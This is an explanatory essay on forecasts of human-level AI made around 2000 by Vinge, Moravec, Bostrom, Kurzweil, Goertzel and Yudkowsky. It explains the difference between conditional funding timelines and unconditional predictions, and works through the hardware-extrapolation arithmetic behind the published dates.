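# Early-2000s forecasts of human-level AI and the conditions attached to them

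## What was being forecast around 2000, and by whom?

Around 2000, a small number of computer scientists, inventors and writers published estimates of when machines would match people in general intellectual ability. Some named a year, while others, most prominently the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel, estimated how long the work would take if it were funded. Most academic AI researchers worked on narrower problems and made no such forecasts. The published estimates are less alike than they appear, because the forecasters were often predicting different events.

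### The terms

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work a person can do, but it is hard to decide whether a given machine qualifies. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to define the term more precisely. Under his definition, the machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Changing these thresholds would change the forecast date. He noted that published forecasts rarely came close to this precision, so two people who disagree about the year may be talking about different machines.

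Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that is competent across many domains rather than one. Around 2002, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the new name came from Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the term in 1997. A small research community then adopted the name, but not all its members used it to mean human-level AI. For example, Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, cites a formulation he wrote with Goertzel, under which an AGI has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".

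A system could meet that standard and still be much less intelligent than a person, and Goertzel (2001) expected this of his own program. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, he predicted that the first version would be well below humans overall, that a version competitive with them would follow a couple of years later, and that a far superior one would follow a few years after that.

Forecasters who wanted a clearer criterion for human-level AI often used the Turing test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing. Judges exchange typed messages with a computer and a person, both out of sight, and the computer passes if it can impersonate a human. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor stressed in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that text is the only information that passes between the parties, and that the machine must use it at least as competently as a person does. Goertzel valued the test for its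 theoretical point that behaviour defines intelligence, but thought it useless as a guide to building anything. His program would have no human body and would never simulate a human precisely, so on his view a machine might do a person's intellectual work and still fail the test.

The Singularity is the point at which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change faster than people can follow. Most accounts place it after human-level AI, since a machine as able as its designers could help design a better one. But *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which did much to spread the idea, defined it as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any means. Besides computers, Vinge listed large networks together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought that amplifying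 human intelligence was probably the easier route. His forecast could therefore come true even if no one had built a human-level AI.

### A field that had stopped giving dates

Optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, according to a companion study of past forecasts (Muehlhauser 2016). Several founders of the field had expected human-level AI within a few decades. By the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was, and after about 1973 few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task, such as configuring computer orders. The collection of forecasts Muehlhauser used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three were based on extrapolating computer power,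 and none had much to do with expert systems.

Some of this caution was deliberate. Patrick Winston of MIT complained to *Fortune*, "We're being whipsawed by our history." Later, at a panel in 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter", and asked his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public.

Nobody can say with much confidence what mainstream researchers privately thought about human-level AI in 2000, because Muehlhauser knows of no expert survey between 1972 and 2005. Their silence does not show that they all believed it was impossible or centuries off. In the 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Muehlhauser concentrated on the earliest decades of AI and lists the 1990s and 2000s among the periods that deserve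 a closer look. Wang, who worked in the field through those years, still gives a similar account. Mainstream AI moved to domain-specific problems in the 1970s and 1980s, and general-purpose systems became a less taboo subject only between about 2004 and 2007.

### The people who still gave dates

Of the 65 individual forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection, 18 come from one fairly close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s. Many of them met on two mailing lists, Extropy and SL4. Extropy was a forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was an offshoot for people who could not be shocked by any idea about the future. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel told the interviewer Liron Shapira that perhaps a tenth of the Extropy subscribers thought it obvious that intelligence could go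 far beyond the human level, while the rest expected somewhat upgraded humans to stay in charge.

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, extrapolated past trends in computing to estimate when a cheap machine would equal a brain in processing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figures in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) to set out a case that machines would surpass people within the first third of the 21st century. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a far larger public with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes the books' common thesis as a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that computing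 and other technologies improve exponentially, and notes that neuroscientists and AI researchers objected to his conclusions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the non-profit Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins to help bring about the Singularity and make sure people survived it. He worked on "Friendly AI", a system that would stay well disposed to people while it rewrote its own code. Peter Voss, a freelance AI theorist, had firm views on why so few of his colleagues worked on general intelligence. Goertzel, a mathematician by training, founded the company Webmind in 1997 to build a general AI and later led a second company, Novamente.

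These people read and argued with one another. Vinge, and later Bostrom, relied on Moravec's hardware trends, and Yudkowsky once gave a talk at Webmind urging its staff to stop what they were doing. Their forecasts are therefore not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Muehlhauser suspects that Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations also influenced many later expert judgements.

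The collection may overrepresent the group. Contractors compiled it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of Yudkowsky's organisation, and Muehlhauser thinks people with contacts in machine learning might have found a rather different set.

### Which event each of them dated

| Forecaster | Event | How it relates to human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any route | Beyond it, and possible without it |
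| Moravec | Brain-equivalent computing power in a cheap machine | A precondition; he expected AI performance to keep pace with hardware |
| Bostrom | Superintelligence: an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | Soon after it |
| Kurzweil | A computer that passes the Turing test; separately, the Singularity | A proxy for it; well after it |
| Goertzel | A first general system that converses and learns; later, parity with people | Before it; the event itself |

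Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030. Kurzweil chose nearly the same year, 2029, but for a machine that could pass as a person in the Turing test. He put the Singularity in the mid-2040s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds it unclear what is supposed to happen then, since the machines he expected by the early 2030s should already be disruptive enough. Goertzel thought the interval between Kurzweil's two dates was too long. In 2001 he guessed that a self-improving program would need a few years to reach superhuman intelligence.

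Bostrom separated the stages more carefully than most. He first asked when the fastest supercomputer would match the brain, then allowed up to ten more years before researchers in general AI could use such a machine, "depending on how much funding is forthcoming". He made a separate estimate for the software. He thought superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, partly because success would attract more funding.

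### Money for general AI, 1998 to 2009

Bostrom allowed ten years because AI researchers had little money by the standards of the computer industry, where he put spending on microchip research and development at $20 to $30 billion a year. He quotes Moravec on the machines AI researchers could afford: $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, when American defence money was plentiful, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. By the 1990s, much of the work ran on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. Budgets fell about as fast as computing became cheaper, so for decades AI programs ran on machines of roughly the same power, about a million instructions per second.

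Moravec (2004) notes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that by the early 2000s several supercomputers could do more than ten trillion operations a second, but roboticists had no access to them. His figures are round, and they suit his long-held view that AI lacked computing power above all, but the gap between the fastest computers and those available to roboticists was real.

The AI industry, which built expert systems, vision systems, robots and the specialised software and hardware for them, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Very little money reached people who wanted to build a general intelligence, and Voss, whom Goertzel quotes, blamed the profession as well as its funders. He estimated that 80% of AI researchers did not want to work on general intelligence, that journals and grant-giving bodies pushed 80% of the rest towards other work, and that 80% of those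 remaining started from mistaken premises. That leaves 0.8% of the field, and he added that nearly all of these people lacked the resources to carry out their ideas. The figures are impressions from inside the group, as Voss had not counted anybody and Goertzel was looking for investors when he passed them on.

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, investors were backing ambitious software firms, so researchers could work on general intelligence without grants if their firm also promised products for the web. Webmind did this, with 50 scientists and engineers on the project at its peak. Internet shares then collapsed in 2000 and 2001, and young technology companies struggled to raise capital. Webmind closed in March 2001, which Goertzel attributed to the collapse, and the core of his team kept working while it looked for new money.

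The recovery was slow. The Singularity Institute sponsored some of Goertzel's early AGI work. In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) still described their field as having kept "a very low profile" among scientists. The first AGI workshop, in 2006, drew around 40 researchers, fewer than Webmind alone had once put on its project. A regular conference followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. In a note added to his paper in March 2008, Bostrom saw somewhat more interest in AGI than a few years earlier but no major breakthrough.

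This evidence doesn't show how much the world spent on general AI in those years. Muehlhauser reports a remark by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about spending on AI of every kind. Russell said that by the mid-2010s industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the field began.

### Two kinds of claim

Forecasters could make their dates conditional on special funding or assume there would be none, and Moravec did both. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce a computer with the brain's power in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. No such effort came, and by the end of the decade he was assuming the commitment of the American weapons laboratories instead, and about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he stopped assuming special funding and asked when the ordinary fall in prices would put enough power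 into a $10,000 computer. His answer was about 2020 or 2030, which was decades later than his earlier dates but no longer depended on anyone deciding to fund an AI project.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) records Kurzweil's best-known forecast, a bet with Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil would lose the bet even if a shortage of research money caused the delay. In 2001, after his company had closed, Goertzel estimated that a first version of his program would take 18 to 24 months, but he began the estimate with the words "Assuming this funding is secured". He later gave a talk called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try".

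Kurzweil made an unconditional prediction that human-level AI would arrive by a certain year, having already accounted for every uncertainty about the world, including funding. Goertzel offered a conditional timeline, in which human-level AI could arrive by a certain year if the work received the money and effort he assumed (the funding condition).

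## How does "it could arrive by" differ from "it will arrive by"?

A forecaster who doubts that AI research will be well funded can consistently believe that ten years of well-funded work would have an even chance of producing human-level AI, and that human-level AI will probably not arrive within ten years.

### The arithmetic

Let F stand for "the funding comes" and t for the date in question. The rules of probability then give:

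P(AI by t) = P(AI by t | F) · P(F) + P(AI by t | not F) · (1 − P(F))

A conditional timeline is about P(AI by t | F), the probability that AI arrives by time t given that the funding F is provided. An unconditional prediction is about P(AI by t), which also depends on how likely the funding is and on what would happen without it.

Suppose a forecaster in 2001 gives human-level AI a 50% chance within ten years if the work is funded and a 2% chance if it isn't, and thinks there is a 5% chance of funding. The overall chance is then 4.4%, with 2.5% from the funded case (0.50 × 0.05) and 1.9% from the unfunded case (0.02 × 0.95). This forecaster could honestly tell an investor that the work, if funded, has an even chance of succeeding by 2011, and still bet heavily against human-level AI arriving by then. The forecaster's median date is 2011 if the work is funded, but the overall median date is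 later.

In this example the overall chance depends mostly on the funding. If the forecaster thought the funding was 90% likely to come, the overall chance would be about 45%. But if the chance of funding stayed at 5%, certainty that a funded project would succeed would raise the overall chance only to 6.9%. Two people who disagree completely about whether a design would work can therefore publish nearly the same unconditional forecast. Someone who thinks funding makes no difference, and gives AI a 4.4% chance either way, would publish the same forecast as the first forecaster.

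The calculation works only if F is defined precisely. "Ten years if we fund it" normally counts from the day the money arrives, whereas t is a calendar date. If the money arrived in 2006, a project that succeeded in 2015 would have finished within the ten years but after 2011. F must therefore mean that a certain amount of money starts arriving by a certain time and continues for as long as the plan requires.

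### What "could" claims

A speaker who says that human-level AI "could" arrive in ten years with enough money may mean that nothing rules it out, that it has a fair chance, or that it is more likely than not once the money is there. None of these phrases has a fixed probability, so the percentages below are only illustrations. The chance of funding stays at 5%, and the chance of success without it stays at 2%.

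| What the speaker means by "could" | Chance if the money comes | Overall chance | Difference between funded and unfunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing rules it out | 4% | 2.1% | 2 points |
| It has a fair chance | 20% | 2.9% | 18 points |
| It is more likely than not | 60% | 4.9% | 58 points |

The overall chance stays below 5% throughout, so the meaning of "could" hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether AI is coming, but it matters a great deal to an investor. The meaning also affects what a failure would show. If a funded project ran for ten years and failed, a speaker who had meant "nothing rules it out" would have nothing to retract, and one who had meant "a fair chance" would have expected failure anyway, but one who had meant "more likely than not" would need to explain the failure.

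Listeners tend to take "can" as a stronger claim than speakers intend. *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) describes experiments in which participants saw a range of values, such as laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and wrote natural sentences using "will" or "can". They wrote that the batteries will last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that they can last 3.5. They used "can" for the top of the range, often in the form "can last up to". Yet in a further experiment, people took "can" to imply that the outcome was probable.

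If AI forecasters use "could" in the same way, "it could arrive in ten years" gives the earliest date they think realistic, and their readers mistake it for the expected date. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used the word "can" and products whose range was known. But people also favored extremes with other words. In related experiments that Juanchich describes, they most often chose the lowest or highest value on offer when they completed sentences about what was certain, unlikely or possible.

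Goertzel's title, "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", contains neither "could" nor "will". It states a condition but no probability, so the audience has to estimate one.

### "If the money comes" and "if we pay for it"

The last column of the table measures what money achieves only if money caused the whole difference. It may not have, because investors prefer work that already looks promising, and such work is more likely to succeed whoever pays for it.

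Statisticians write P(A | B) for the chance of A when one observes B, and P(A | do(B)) for the chance of A when someone causes B. The blogger Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high levels of it are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death slightly at most.

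The same thing can happen with research money. Imagine 1,000 versions of the year 2001 that all look alike to the forecaster. In 100 of them, a workable design for human-level AI is within reach. Investors can partly tell which ones these are, so they fund the work in 30 of the 100 promising versions and in only 20 of the other 900. If funded work succeeds within ten years in 80% of the promising versions and 5% of the rest, it succeeds in 24 plus 1, or 25, of the 50 funded versions. The forecaster is right to say that if the money comes, the chance of success within ten years is 50%.

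Now suppose that a foundation pays for the work in all 1,000 versions without looking at the design. It gets 80 successes from the promising versions and 45 from the others, for a success rate of 12.5%. Money is as effective as before, but the chance of success is four times higher when investors choose, because their decision to pay is evidence that the design is good.

The size of this gap depends on how well investors choose. If they follow fashion and can't tell good designs from bad ones, there is no gap. It could reverse if governments mainly funded work on problems so hard that private investors had given up on them.

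Dynomight discusses futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to guide decisions using betting markets on their consequences. Hanson warned in 2013 that a decision can reveal information that only the decision makers have, so bets conditional on the decision partly reflect that information. His reply to Dynomight, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, points out that the problem disappears when the bets are conditional on decisions made at random. Similarly, a funder who chose AI projects by lottery would learn the effect of the money separately from the effect of skill in choosing projects.

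"If we really, really try" describes what would happen if we made the effort, so the matching probability is P(AI by t | do(F)). The overall chance is calculated with P(AI by t | F), which also reflects how investors choose what to fund. A forecaster who estimates one and uses it as the other will mislead either the investor or the public.

### A plan with a date

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, treat as a prediction anything that constrains what we expect of the future, so conditional claims qualify. They divide predictions about AI into four types:

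- Timelines and outcome predictions say when AI will reach some milestone. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is one.
- Scenarios say what will follow if certain conditions hold. For example, human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy would cause mass unemployment.
- Plans say that if someone decides to carry out a specific plan, they will reach a particular goal, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
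- Issues and metastatements are about obstacles to AI or about the field as a whole. The physicist David Deutsch's view that AI requires a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, belongs here.

"Ten years if we try" is a plan because it depends on a decision people can make. It also gives a date, as a timeline does, and Armstrong and Sotala accept that their types of prediction overlap. They left the study of plans to later work, and all 95 predictions they analysed statistically are timelines.

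A plan has to specify what people should do. "Try" doesn't, so only the design behind the slogan can make it a plan that anyone could assess. Carrying out the plan also has to be enough to reach the goal. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, distinguish "grind", where hard work and resources will predictably get there, from "insight", where someone must first have a new and unexpected idea. They think managers can often estimate grind quite well, at least for projects they are not directly involved in. Insight is much harder to date, and their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If Deutsch is right, human-level AI needs insight, and funding can give people time to look for it but can't guarantee that they will find it within ten years.

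### The Dartmouth proposal

The document that gave artificial intelligence its name was a plan of this kind. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months in the summer of 1956 studying how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems if "a carefully selected group of scientists" worked on it together for a summer. According to *The Dartmouth Conference 1956*, an online history of the meeting, they addressed the proposal to the Rockefeller Foundation, hoping it would cover the costs.

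The condition was scientists' time rather than better machines. McCarthy and colleagues conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs" that made full use of existing machines.

Armstrong and colleagues classify the proposal as a plan, ask how it should have looked in 1955, and find it impressive. The proposers were as expert as anyone could be, and some had built working computers. They had broken the problem into parts and pointed to earlier results. They were used to making simple models of complicated problems and then improving them, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Nobody had yet noticed that tasks people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, can be harder for a computer than advanced mathematics.

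A critic could still have objected at the time that the IBM 701, which one of the proposers had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected such a machine to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that every task on the list was much harder than the proposers had supposed, and that their prediction was unusually wrong for such a plausible one.

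This verdict concerns how easy the proposers thought the work would be. They promised only a "significant advance" on at least one problem and didn't define it, so it's hard to judge whether the literal claim was true. Unlike many funding conditions, theirs was at least partly met. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* confirms that a small group gathered in 1956, though that alone doesn't establish that ten people worked together for two months.

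Despite its expertise and careful breakdown of the work, the Dartmouth group badly underestimated the difficulty. Later plans could make the same mistake when estimating P(AI by t | F), so meeting condition F does not make that estimate reliable.

### Projections and predictions in other fields

Climate scientists have separate words for the two kinds of claim. The glossary of the United Nations climate panel (IPCC, 2018) defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve. A climate projection is the climate's response to an assumed scenario, for example of greenhouse-gas emissions, and the scenario rests on assumptions "that may or may not be realised". In these terms, "ten years if the money comes" is a projection. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, says in its glossary entry *prediction* that a projection becomes a forecast or prediction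 once someone calls it the most likely outcome.

Demographers had a less scientific reason for adopting the distinction, which was that it protected them from blame. According to Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, they made no careful distinction between terms for their figures about the future until the mid-1940s. Then the birth rate rose unexpectedly and the official forecasts went badly wrong. Demand was too strong for the agencies to stop publishing, so they began to call their figures projections, meaning that they had worked out the consequences of stated assumptions without endorsing them. Users went on reading the figures as forecasts, reasoning that an agency would hardly have chosen its assumptions unless it thought them realistic.

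A funding condition can protect a forecaster in the same way. If the money never comes, the forecaster has not been wrong, but readers may have remembered only the ten years. Conditional claims can still be definite. Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues show in *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting* (2004) that demographers can attach probabilities to the outcomes within each scenario, which lets policymakers ask "what if" questions without treating the answers as certain. A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 50% chance if a stated sum arrives has made a definite claim about the funded case.

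### Forecasts that change their own condition

Keyfitz thought self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts hardly mattered in his field, because so little was known about what makes populations grow or shrink. A company that plans a new computer around a population forecast won't change the birth rate. But a forecast about AI can affect its own outcome when the audience includes the people who decide whether to fund it. The Dartmouth group was asking for money, and Goertzel was looking for investors in 2001.

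Suppose the forecast of an even chance within ten years attracts enough investors to raise the chance of funding from 5% to 20%. If nothing else changed, the overall chance of human-level AI by 2011 would rise from 4.4% to 11.6%. But people who invest because of a forecast may be worse at spotting a workable design than those who would have invested anyway. Suppose the new investors fund 150 of the 1,000 versions of 2001, chosen at random from the 950 that would otherwise have had no money. Funded work then succeeds about 20% of the time instead of 50%, and the overall chance rises only to about 5.7%. The forecast has made funding, its own condition, more likely, but it has also made the 50% estimate too high.

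Forecasts can also discourage funding. Someone who hears that human-level AI will arrive by 2029 whatever happens may see no need to fund it. Failed promises can deter later funders, as McDermott feared in 1984 when he warned of an AI winter.

A pessimistic forecast can also mislead an investor who takes it as a judgment of the work itself. The 4.4% in the example is low largely because the forecaster expects investors to refuse. Investors deciding whether to pay need to know the chance of success if they do, which is 12.5% if they choose blindly and higher if they choose well. If they all refuse because of the 4.4% figure, the chance falls to about 2%, and the pessimist will probably be right.

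## What did the dated predictions of the period rest on?

Most of the dates that futurists published around 2000 came from a calculation about hardware. The forecaster estimated the brain's computing power, extended a trend in the speed or price of computers, and found the year in which machines would catch up. The calculation did not cover software, which required a separate assumption. The dates were therefore conditional too, though funding for AI research was rarely the main condition.

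### Reading a year off the trend

Moravec began with the retina, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres lead out of it, each signalling edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to compute one signal. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second, or one billion. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it should take about 10^14 (100 trillion) instructions a second.

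Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running at about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because Moravec had no separate measurement of how much of his brainpower Kasparov was using.

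Bostrom took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound by counting neurons. The brain has about 10^11 of them, each with about 5,000 synapses, the connections that carry signals. At 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal, that comes to 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second, which he gave as 10^17. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12. The waiting time then follows from a formula:

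years to wait = doubling time × log₂(speed needed ÷ speed today)

Reaching the lower bound requires 67 times the speed of 1997, or about six doublings. Supercomputers reach it in 2004 if speeds double every 12 months, and in 2007 if they double every 18 months. The table applies the formula to other values, including the two-year doubling time that Moravec gives for the decades after the Second World War.

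| Operations per second needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Bostrom's lower bound) | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 10^15 | 2007 | 2012 | 2017 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom's upper bound) | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |

Bostrom's published dates are up to two years later than these. He gives 2004 to 2008 for the lower bound and 2015 to 2024 for the upper bound. A brain estimate ten times higher adds 3.3 doublings, or about three years at the fastest rate and five at the middle one, so even a large error in that estimate moves the date by only a few years. An error in the doubling time matters more when the target is far off, because it affects every doubling along the way. At the upper bound, a doubling time of 24 months instead of 12 moves the date back 16 years.

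The formula also implies that extra funding could bring the hardware date forward only a little. Bostrom mentions that the US government had ordered a supercomputer twice as fast as the 1997 record holder for $94 million, and concludes that even massive extra funding would add only modestly to computing power in the short term. If ten times the money bought ten times the speed, it would bring the date forward by the same three to five years.

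### Which computer has to match the brain

Moravec expected the hardware in the 2020s, about 20 years later than Bostrom's lower-bound dates, although both used 10^14 operations per second. They differed because Bostrom's dates were for the world's best supercomputers and Moravec's were for a machine that cost about $1,000. Moravec saw no reason to use a $20 million computer to make one artificial person when millions of real people were available for much less.

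According to Moravec, an individual AI program in 1998 could use about 500 million instructions a second. Reaching 10^14 instructions a second would take 17.6 doublings, which would end in 2016, 2024 or 2033, depending on which of the three doubling times holds. The 1998 machines probably cost more than $1,000, which would make the dates for a $1,000 machine a few years later. Moravec himself forecast that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030.

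This date stayed about the same despite large changes in the figures used to calculate it. Moravec recounted in 2004 that he had estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations a second in 1974, 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. The last increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Between the mid-1980s and the 1990s he also lowered the price of the machine from $10,000 to $1,000. Together, the higher estimate and lower price meant that a dollar had to buy 100 times as much computing. The date still came out at about 2030 because new data showed that computing costs were falling faster than before. Each revision may have been justified, but the steady date isn't evidence that the method was accurate, because the changes happened to cancel out.

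Bostrom's lower-bound date for hardware proved correct. In a postscript of October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He also reported on Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate brain tissue in great detail. Simulating a whole brain that way would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, 200 times his upper bound, which would add another 8 to 11 years to the later dates.

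For the software, Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need 15 years, until 2012, to learn enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to use them. The main risk to this estimate was that the brain might depend on a vast amount of inborn wiring, which someone would have to work out and copy. He thought this unlikely because the cortex is adaptable. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features.

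Even so, Bostrom did not predict that AI would arrive when the hardware did. In 2008 he explained that he had chosen the words "the case for" deliberately and could have outlined a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The writer Kevin Kelly put 2004 next to Bostrom's name in a list of predictions, but Bostrom's median date was later than 2033.

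### Vinge's range and Kurzweil's two dates

Vinge based his forecast "largely" on the hardware trend. A critic had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making such claims for 30 years, so Vinge gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the predicted AI arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain.

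Vinge also described how he could be wrong. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware parity was 10 to 40 years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might be too weak by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, the Singularity might never happen. By the formula, closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or 33 to 50 years at Bostrom's two rates. Vinge wrote "never" because he expected that, in that case, engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s.

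Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 also rests mostly on extrapolating hardware progress, combined with a belief that the understanding needed for the software is growing exponentially, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. Kurzweil acknowledged in *The Singularity Is Near* that computing capacity was "necessary but not sufficient", as AI Impacts quotes him, and expected researchers to get the rest by reverse-engineering the brain. His date for the Singularity, 2045, comes from the same kind of extrapolation. He projected that the computing capacity added each year in the 2040s would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he was writing.

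In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil used speech recognition to show that software improves too. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By the time he wrote, such software cost $50. But faster computers explain part of that improvement, and a cheaper product doesn't show that understanding of the brain grows at a steady rate.

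In July 2006 he nonetheless told a meeting of senior AI researchers why they could expect a machine able to pass the Turing test within 25 years. According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he stressed the value of studying technology trends, but also stressed that children could still do things machines could not.

Kurzweil's wager with Kapor is for $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does, according to *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). The bet's rules made the 2029 forecast much more precise. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text message, spending two hours on each interview. Under the rules quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, the interviews total 24 hours, and the judges must not know any of the three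 people, even by reputation.

### Yudkowsky's forecasts and targets

Yudkowsky gave several dates between 1999 and 2002, and some of them were goals. In *Re: Singularity?* (1999), a mailing-list message, he said he thought other AI researchers would take until 2020 "if I'm not running things". He wanted to finish by 2005. His manifesto *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set a target of 2010 but said this was not the most likely date. He chose it as the probable deadline for building a friendly superhuman AI before someone used nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, to destroy humanity. He announced the plan on New Year's Day in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), with the condition "Assuming we get started soon".

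A year later, a correspondent recalled that Yudkowsky's date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, and asked what 2008 was based on. In his reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), Yudkowsky first cited his own work, saying he now believed he had figured out how to build the AI himself on a network of ordinary computers.

He had also cut his estimate of the computing power required by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued that neurons are slow, working at about 200 cycles a second, so the brain needs huge numbers of them in parallel to do what a fast computer can do in sequence. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a cut of that size means sufficient hardware arrives 15 to 20 years earlier. The cut could account for the whole move from 2025 to 2008 even if he had made no progress on the design.

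By January 2002 his range was 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely (*Re: When Singularity?*, 2002). He was working full-time to bring the event about, so the range probably also reflected his confidence in his own project, even though it looks like an unconditional prediction.

One reader mistook an illustration of Yudkowsky's for a forecast, and used the doubling times in his essay to calculate that progress would become infinitely fast in March 2004. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: The Dazzle Effect* (2001) that the sequence was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it could start only once computers were running AI researchers as capable as humans.

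### What the trend took for granted

All the dates based on hardware depend on computing continuing to improve at about its past rate, a trend known as Moore's law after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. Bostrom stated this condition openly. He thought the law had little predictive power beyond about 2012 and warned that it could slow if spending on chip research levelled off. Moravec was more confident. He noted that engineers had written in the mid-1970s that chips were close to their limits, but progress then sped up because companies with enough to gain moved solutions from the laboratory into production.

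The forecasters also had to assume that no war or other disaster would wreck the computer industry, and that governments would not stop the work. Vinge and Bostrom both thought that the economic and military advantages of better AI would defeat any attempt at a ban. Yudkowsky took the risk of disaster seriously enough to base his target date on it. The largest assumption was that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

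Suppose a forecaster gives the hardware trend an 80% chance of continuing, a 95% chance that no disaster intervenes and a 50% chance that the software is ready in time. If these three conditions are independent, the chance that human-level AI arrives by the projected date is 38%. The forecaster can therefore be confident about the hardware and still think human-level AI will probably arrive late.

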